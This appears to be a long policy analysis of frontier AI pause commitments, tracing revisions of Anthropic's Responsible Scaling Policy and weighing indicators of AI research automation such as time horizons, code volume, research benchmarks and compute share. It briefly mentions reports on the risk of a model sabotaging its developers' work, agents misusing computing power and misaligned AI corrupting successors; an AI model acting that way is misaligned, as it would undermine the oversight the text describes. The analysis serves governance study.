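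These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but the commitment is still no stronger than the least careful company in the industry allows. They also assume that the harm comes from release. A user who can already get dangerous weapons advice from one company gains little when a second offers equally dangerous advice, but a second company automating its research may add a good deal of danger by making the race closer.

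Google DeepMind also argues that securing one company's models does less good if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another. In February 2025 it went further and said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It is unclear how many rivals would have to fall short, and by how much, before the company could depart from the protocols.

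### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's revisions to its framework show how a promise to pause can weaken in stages. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still summarized the 2023 policy as a public promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, introduced a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It also removed some of the early warning by making two changes to testing. First, it replaced the sixfold margin of effective compute that the first policy had aimed for with informal estimates of how much Anthropic's models would improve. Anthropic had found that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that margin, and concluded that it couldn't predict such margins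 with confidence. Second, the new version lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

A margin of this kind gives less warning as research speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the baseline in an example Anthropic later gave, a sixfold margin provides almost ten months' warning. At double the rate of progress, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the same margin lasts less than five months, which is shorter than a six-month testing interval.

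The same version downgraded an older trigger, under which Anthropic had planned to tighten its safeguards once a model could replicate itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, called only for further tests and faster preparation. It explained that it had set that level partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more. That is a sensible reason to revise a threshold, but it also shows how a developer can come to see an early trigger as premature once its models get closer to it.

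In March 2025, version 2.1 divided the research threshold into two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which Anthropic interpreted as fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

AI R&D-4 was the policy's closest equivalent to an early automation trigger. Labour uplift has to be much larger than the acceleration factor, so a company could probably automate a junior post before its overall pace had doubled. At that level, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. A pause would follow only if Anthropic couldn't make this case.

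With Version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, the same month it first applied that standard. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic called this a minor change and argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of outside users.

### The rewrite of February 2026

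On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise to pause. The company separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the most demanding safeguards, including security that could keep out most state-backed thieves, into the second group and wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

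Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, since its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but the results weren't strong evidence of danger. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the highest safeguards alone. For example, a report by the research institute RAND, which Anthropic cited, found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

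The rewrite also removed AI R&D-4, leaving a single research threshold, based on the old AI R&D-5 test of fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic noted that it might be sensible to add earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding requirements, but it didn't add any. Removing AI R&D-4 may matter almost as much for the timing of a pause as the loss of the promise itself.

Some commitments to delay remain, in an appendix about competitors:

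- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay its own models until its protections are at least as good.
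- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" refers to the research threshold, so both commitments to delay begin only when Anthropic has crossed that threshold or, if it has a clear lead, is about to. The two commitments also leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless. It has no clear lead, and not every rival can make a strong argument for safety, so neither commitment applies. In the first model of the previous section, this kind of race led to the fewest precautions.

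Even a clear lead may not support a long pause. If a three-month delay cut a six-month lead in half, as in the earlier example, Anthropic would have to decide whether the remaining three months were still a significant lead, probably without knowing what its rivals had built in private.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 2 April, made two changes that bear on timing. First, it clarified that a doubling meant twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of the company's researchers, which puts the threshold later than some readers may have assumed. It also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the progress the company would expect without significant help from AI. Second, it said the company would "strongly consider pausing" in circumstances that the appendix didn't cover. This preserves the company's freedom to stop but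 gives outsiders no commitment they can enforce. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company used this freedom to delay a training run in November.

### What GovAI made of the change

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the rewrite as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

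The default matters most when little is known about competitors. Anthropic previously needed a reason to relax its safeguards, so they stayed in place when it knew little about its rivals. Now it needs clear or strong evidence before it has to delay, so when it lacks that evidence it can proceed without the stronger safeguards.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the rewrite. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Breaking a promise would have attracted public scrutiny, whereas admitting to high risk in a report probably wouldn't get the same reaction, so the rewrite reduced *P* in the honouring condition.

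They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on its exception for competitors when the time came, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its models added. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

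The old promise also put the people assessing a model under pressure to conclude that it hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have meant ruinous safeguards or a pause for the company. Dropping the promise removes that pressure, but so would having outsiders assess whether the condition was met. The problem comes from combining a severe consequence, a subjective test and a judge with a stake in the result, and a drafter can change any of the three.

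### Whether the promise was binding

The rewrite led to a dispute about what Anthropic had promised. Some critics recalled many conversations in which employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Some people had relied on it in making career decisions. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, and that he had never expected such policies to produce a substantial voluntary pause.

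The texts give each side some support. The 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, so readers had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from its promise. A footnote in version 2.0 broadened the exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make the case for regulation to the United States government. The promise was conditional from that point, but the company kept summarizing it without the condition. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

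Anthropic could also change the policy. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can appoint directors. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. The procedure for changing a policy therefore matters as much as the pause condition when judging whether a company will honour that condition.

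### Whether a pause was due

According to Anthropic, no pause was due when it dropped the promise. A pause would have been due only if a model had crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards in place. The company had been applying its ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons since May 2025, as a precaution, because it could no longer show that the risk was low.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for research automation. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case, and to pause only if it failed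 to make one.

A strict reader could challenge this finding. Since version 2.0, Anthropic had required itself to show that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold, and a company that struggles to rule out a threshold arguably hasn't shown this. The objection justifies asking Anthropic for that evidence, but it doesn't establish that a pause was due. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it gave as its reason for the rewrite, pausing alone while careless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen".

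### Withdrawing a promise before it falls due

Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise to pause before the trigger took effect, rather than refusing to pause afterward, because it expected keeping the promise to be too burdensome. This supports the claim that developers abandon burdensome promises. The contrasting outcome with ASL-3 also supports it. Those safeguards were feasible with a reasonable burden, and Anthropic put them in place even though it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

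The support for an early trigger is weaker. Anthropic dropped the promise more than eight months before it declared that its research had met the twofold threshold, and OpenAI had weakened its own commitment ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. Both companies cited what rivals might do, and that concern persuaded them without a doubling of their research pace. The burden Anthropic described came largely from safeguards that no company could build alone, and building them alone would be just as impossible at the old pace.

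A defender of the timing argument could answer that Anthropic saw the speed-up coming. AI R&D-5 was a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and the company wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. But this is one company's decision, and Anthropic gave several reasons for it, so we can't tell how much the prospect of faster research contributed.

The honouring condition in the previous section left out this option of withdrawing early. Let *A* be the penalty for withdrawing a promise in advance and *q* the chance that its trigger will take effect. If the pause would cost more than it was worth to the developer, the developer does better to withdraw when

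*A* < *q* × (the smaller of *C* − *B* and *P*).

The bracketed term is the developer's loss from the promise if the trigger takes effect, since the developer will then either pause or break its word, whichever loses it less. In the earlier example, *C* was 10, *B* was 8 and *P* was 3, so the developer would have paused at a net loss of 2. If the trigger has an even chance of taking effect, the expected loss is 1, and the developer will withdraw the promise now if doing so loses it less than that. A developer may therefore withdraw a promise before the trigger takes effect, even if it would have kept the promise afterwards.

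An earlier trigger may reduce *C* − *B*, but it also raises *q*, because models are more likely to reach a lower threshold. Suppose that an early trigger has a 90 percent chance of taking effect, with a net loss (*C* − *B*) of 2. A late one has a 50 percent chance, with a net loss of 4, which the developer can limit to 3 by breaking the promise and accepting the penalty. The expected loss is 1.8 for the early promise and 1.5 for the late one, so the developer has more reason to withdraw the early one. An early trigger does leave less time to reconsider, though, and Anthropic dropped its promise 29 months after making it.

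## Choosing an indicator of research automation

In current frameworks, most research-automation thresholds take effect after research has sped up. A drafter who wants an earlier trigger needs an indicator that changes before research speeds up. Outsiders should be able to check it, because otherwise only the company that would have to pause can say whether a pause is due. It should be hard to manipulate, since staff and managers will know that a high reading would trigger a pause. It should also give few false alarms, because a developer that has paused unnecessarily has a good excuse to rewrite the rule.

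It is hard to find an indicator that gives early warning with few false alarms. A model first becomes able to do a research task. Staff then hand that task over and get more done, algorithms improve faster, and eventually new models improve faster too. Indicators from the start of this sequence give the most notice, but the speed-up may never follow, while those from the end move only after it has happened.

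| Indicator | Moves early? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to game? | Few false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys of labour uplift | Yes | Only with access to staff | No | No |
| Share or volume of code written by AI | Yes | Only with access to company records | No | No |
| Task time horizons | Yes | Yes, for released models | Partly | No |
| Research benchmarks | Yes | Yes, for released models | If the tasks stay secret | Depends on the tasks |
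| Slope of a capability index | No | Yes, for released models | Fairly | Yes, over a long enough period |
| Share of computing power spent on research | Possibly | Only with access to usage records | Depends on the accounting rules | No |

### Asking staff and counting code

The easiest way to estimate labour uplift is to ask staff how much more they get done. Anthropic's staff estimated a factor of four in April 2026, and by early November their informal estimates had reached about twelve, according to Cotra.

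Survey answers about uplift depend on how respondents interpret the question. In Cotra's sense, a tenfold uplift means every researcher gets ten days of work done in each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. If a survey doesn't specify which comparison to make, its results will mix two different quantities.

People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. More trials of this kind could correct the survey estimates, but they are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that the tasks developers submitted depended partly on which work they expected AI to speed up. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer measures how much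 they get done.

If a survey could trigger a pause, staff would have a reason to understate how much AI speeds up their research, especially if they own shares in the company. Anonymity would protect staff who answer candidly, but it wouldn't remove that motive.

Code is easier to count. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, so that share can rise only a little more, however far research automation goes. The volume of code can keep growing. By Anthropic's count, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

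Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that this eightfold increase in code implies a labour uplift of about 2.8 if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and AI helps with nothing else. The calculation uses the simplest economic model, in which research work grows with the square root of the amount of code under these assumptions.

The estimated labour uplift hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), researchers who code faster shift their time to the work that now limits their progress. Eight times as much code then implies that they write it about 23 times as fast and spend only a sixth of their time on it, and the uplift is about 2.75. If code substitutes well (an elasticity of 2), they spend most of their time coding, so a fivefold increase in speed is enough to produce eight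 times as much code, and the uplift is about 2.9.

The weaker assumption is that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If the true figure is 1.8, Anthropic's eightfold increase falls to about 4.4-fold and the labour uplift falls to about 2.1. Staff may also write tools and charts they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding alone, though some colleagues at METR trust a single measure less.

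A company could reduce its code volume by asking for tidier code, or increase it without any gain in research by letting agents write at length. Code volume is therefore better as a reason to investigate than as the sole basis for a pause.

### How long a task a model can finish

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time horizon measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

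Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. One reason is that the older tests had become too easy for models. In January, METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart.

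The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Strong models can still fail the longer tasks, but testers more often have to guess how long a person would need to do them. Open-ended tasks can't be scored automatically, so people have to judge the results.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people would shift the date on which a pause takes effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's completion times would raise or lower every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate of growth, an error of that size would make a threshold take effect about four months early or late. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

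The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. But a trigger based on the doubling time assumes that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Several rapid doublings might only mean that models had reached a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

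Companies can also raise a model's time horizon without speeding up research. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning, which developers already train for. One or two more successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. A company that wanted to avoid a trigger could keep the horizon shorter by leaving such tasks out of its training.

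Real work also differs from the tests. METR (2026) pointed out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve collaboration. None of the tasks required a model to go back and forth with a person.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80 percent success rate. The horizons on the companies' own work were 33 and 41 times shorter. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models would reach a given threshold on real work about a year and a half later than on the benchmark. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the METR horizons from capability-index scores. Even so, a rule that sets its threshold at "a week of work" needs to specify whether that means benchmark tasks or the companies' own work.

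### Testing research skill directly

Research also requires deciding what to try and what to conclude from the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from coding. They wrote eight problems typical of AI development, such as choosing training data, and kept them unpublished. The model under test could only describe experiments and read the results, while a fixed second model wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours.

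Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt was the baseline. A model's score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This looks like the kind of early signal that someone drafting a pause commitment wants.

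However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. The same experiment supports opposite conclusions about whether AI's research skill is improving faster than before. A drafter has to choose which measure to use, because a company may value reaching the same result sooner or reaching a better one.

The benchmark is also too imprecise to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold close to its score. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so people could easily dispute whether it had crossed a threshold of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score.

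Test conditions may also affect the result. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when the scoring method was hidden on four problems. Making the same model think for longer between experiments made it 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53 percent more. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both suggest that a trigger should fix the budget and the instructions as well as the benchmark. Otherwise the developer can choose the conditions that give the result it prefers.

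Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none contained a component that was missing from the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, which may mean that careful adjustment works better than invention on these problems. The result doesn't show that models were less inventive than people on them.

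Models do worse on tasks where people have to judge the quality of an idea. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs with fairly strong agreement. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. *TASTE* estimates that human researchers would choose it 77 percent of the time.

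*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to write research proposals from papers available in 2025, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on specific approaches. Agreement with later papers is an imperfect test, since a good idea that nobody else pursued would score badly.

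METR's November update included similar work. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures didn't prevent the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. Anthropic's internal models may have better judgment than the public ones METR tested, but people can also supply the judgment while AI does the rest of the work. A trigger that requires models to match people's judgment would therefore probably take effect too late for a drafter who wants to act before the speed-up.

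### Measuring the pace of progress

The slope of a capability index is closer to what the timing argument is about. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, so a company gains little by training for any one of them. But the index depends on a statistical model, so it is hard to know whether a ten-point gain represents the same improvement at every level.

Establishing a slope also takes several models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The pace may therefore have already passed a threshold of 2 or still be some way below it.

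The apparent trend also depends on which models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew Anthropic's internal index using different subsets of models. A single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted the data well. If that description is right, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time gain.

Measurements over short periods are especially unreliable. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, its models gain about 7 points in three months, compared with 3.6 at half that pace. The same data include two pairs of models with the same date, and the models within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay thinks each pair consists of versions of one model. The choice of version could therefore account for almost half of the difference between the two three-month gains. A drafter can reduce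 false alarms by requiring a longer period, but the speed-up then continues for longer before the trigger takes effect.

Outsiders can calculate the slope only for released models. METR had access to Anthropic's internal index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so others could not fully check the conclusion.

Public contests provide some evidence that anyone can inspect. METR has sorted the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. But the speedrun involves small models and provides little evidence about the unreleased systems that companies use internally.

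### Following the computing power

A company that hands research to AI needs chips to run the AI, so the share of its computing power used for research could rise before progress speeds up. Records of computing use are also more concrete than opinions about productivity. Davidson observes that companies can roughly estimate one another's stock of chips, which reassures them that no rival is making extremely rapid progress. They lose that reassurance if software improves quickly without more chips.

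A share can also fall while research grows. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and gives 50 to research. A year later it has 300 units and gives 100 to research, because it has many more customers to serve. The research share has fallen from 50 to 33 percent, although the computing power given to research has doubled. A drafter should therefore look at the amount given to research as well as the share.

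Neither figure measures how well the company uses its chips. If a model chooses experiments twice as efficiently as the staff it replaces, the company can reach the same results with half the computing time. On Jaffe and Sherburn's problems, this efficiency has improved much faster than most companies could add chips. Their test ran one experiment at a time, so the gain may differ for a company that runs thousands at once.

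The company also decides what counts as research. It could record an experiment as product development, or a model improvement as safety work. Davidson has suggested that companies with highly capable AI should use at least twice as much computing power to run it on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) as on improving capabilities, but doubts that they could separate the two cleanly. An auditor would need an agreed definition of research and access to individual computing jobs, since a total would hide how the company classified them.

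### Existing proposals for early warning

Davidson's 2025 proposal combines two indicators, so that one can detect automation that the other misses. The threat is that AI speeds up AI research just when companies most need to be careful. Dangerous capabilities could then appear faster than anyone can manage them, a company could gain illegitimate power through a vast AI workforce, and rivals could feel they must rush to avoid falling behind.

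At the danger threshold of three times the 2020–23 pace, a company that had been halving the computing power needed to train a given model every 12 months would halve it every four months, an eightfold reduction in a year. Davidson thinks that pace would probably require AI to automate more than three quarters of research tasks.

One warning sign is that the pace of software progress has already doubled. A company would measure its progress every two months, and the sign would appear once it had made three years' worth of progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The long period helps avoid mistaking a lucky streak for a lasting speed-up. If AI is very likely to be the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. Even this shorter test can be met only after half a year at the faster pace, and a sudden speed-up could more than triple the pace of progress before then.

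The other warning sign therefore relies on testing a model's abilities before its effect on progress is visible. For instance, the company might give the model ten research tasks to complete alone, and argue that if it fails more than half of them, it won't speed up research very much. The tasks must be easy enough that any model capable of tripling the pace of research would almost certainly pass. Many weaker models will pass too, so false alarms are likely.

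Davidson proposes a way to make those false alarms less disruptive. If the company thinks an alarm is false, it pauses and lets a few employees use the model, measuring the effect on their work with a randomized trial and a survey. If it then decides to continue, it reviews that decision every month for six months and sets a new test that would trigger another pause. An early, sensitive indicator is much easier to accept if it first triggers an investigation.

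To continue after a confirmed warning, the company would need security that could withstand attacks by a well-funded state and by its own best models. It would also have to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and have an outside organisation approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Davidson gives lower priority to a speed limit, better forecasts and a company structure that can put the public interest above profit.

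*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* proposes two thresholds that came out of a workshop with 20 participants. A company reaches the first when going without AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers would. By then it should understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power. The suggested indicators are how much code AI writes, how long a task it can perform, and how helpful staff say it is.

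This definition usefully covers AI's contribution as a whole. But to measure the loss directly, a company would have to take AI away from some of its teams, and the more AI contributes, the more this would slow their research. Without such a trial, the company would have to estimate the loss from the same surveys and counts as before.

The second threshold concerns AI agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, a company should have security against very well-resourced attackers, and should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risks that its AI-accelerated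 research creates.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* proposes no specific metric for this second threshold, because forecasting such a change requires varied evidence that is hard to specify in advance. It describes both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They serve as deadlines for preparation, and anyone drafting a pause commitment would have to add an indicator to use either one as a trigger.

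Most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare, so the deadlines require a lot of notice. OpenAI released o1, whose multiplier was only 0.07, less than two years before Opus 5.5 overtook the experts in TasteVal. To give two years' warning that models would overtake experts, a trigger would have had to take effect when the best models were still less than a tenth as efficient as an expert.

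### What the same number means on different scales

Several of these proposals use the number two but apply it to different quantities. Cotra provides a way to convert between them. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only software progress, software has to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double.

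Let *h* be the share of progress that came from software before the speed-up, and *s* the factor by which software progress accelerates. Overall progress then accelerates by

*a* = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*).

If software supplied half of all progress, doubling the total requires *s* = 3, and if it supplied two thirds, *s* = 2.5 is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the speed-up at Anthropic, or AI's contribution to it, may be somewhat less than a doubling.

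Software progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and AI adds only labour, the labour uplift has to be the square of the software uplift *s*. An *s* of 2 to 3 therefore requires a labour uplift of about 4 to 9.

By the same formula, if AI doubles the amount of work that staff get done, software progress becomes √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Overall progress becomes only 1.2 times as fast if software had accounted for half of it, and 1.3 times as fast if software had accounted for two thirds.

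The next table applies these assumptions to four rules that all use a threshold of two. The first row also uses Kwa's square-root relation between code and labour.

| What has doubled | Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Work that staff get done | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Software progress | 4 | 2 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Overall progress | 6–9 | 2.5–3 | 2 |

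Three of the four rows correspond to real proposals. The first threshold in *Bare Minimum Mitigations* belongs in the second row, since losing half the staff halves the available labour. Davidson's pause belongs in the third row, and Anthropic's current research threshold in the fourth.

The conversion is rough. A company that also moves more computing power to experiments, as Tadepalli thinks Anthropic did, needs less labour uplift for the same software speedup. The uplift needed also rises over time, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and AI has to contribute more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress at Anthropic, the necessary uplift is perhaps 10, close to the 12 that staff report. A fixed threshold for labour uplift would therefore correspond to a smaller acceleration factor the later a company reached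 it.

Different indicators can also give different results for the same company. Kwa's calculation converts Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to overall progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, well below METR's estimate of twice as fast. The calculation leaves out any help with choosing or interpreting experiments, and it stops in June, while METR's estimate runs to October. Either difference could explain part of the gap, as could extra computing power.

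These differences could shift the date of a pause by many months. Anthropic's staff reported a labour uplift of 4 in April and about 12 in early November, which implies a doubling about every four and a half months. At that rate, a company would take seven to ten months to go from a labour uplift of 2 to one between 6 and 9, the range that would double its overall progress. A threshold based on code output would be reached even earlier. Anthropic's code output per person had already risen to 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, about a year before METR estimated that the company's overall pace had doubled.

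## Setting the threshold, and what happened when Anthropic neared its own

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met its own threshold for research automation. The episode is the closest thing yet to a trial of an automation trigger, and it shows how hard it is to tell in time that research has reached a given pace, even with a company's internal data. It cannot show whether a developer would keep a promise that went against its own interests, because meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to pause.

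### What Anthropic means by dramatic acceleration

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, which the company doesn't think its newest model is close to doing. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that the company has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
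2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

The policy therefore has two baselines, and the pace has to be double both. It doesn't say how long the new pace must last.

In the July revision, Anthropic also settled what happens if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI doubled it back to its earlier level. Half of the company's progress would then be due to AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met because the overall pace had stayed the same. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

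The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report, the periodic document in which Anthropic assesses its models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans the security research, logging and alignment tests described earlier. It must also get an outside review of any risk report on models past the threshold if the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. The company promises to delay development only in the narrow cases that depend on its competitors.

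### The risk reports of February and August

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models. METR reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of later tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a whole field of research.

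Readers also could not see much of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, which it only summarized.

By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), it was less confident in that judgment than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. The company also had a stronger model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

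The private version of the August report put Anthropic closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version could easily have assumed that the company was safely below the threshold.

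METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed what METR called the early warning threshold. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

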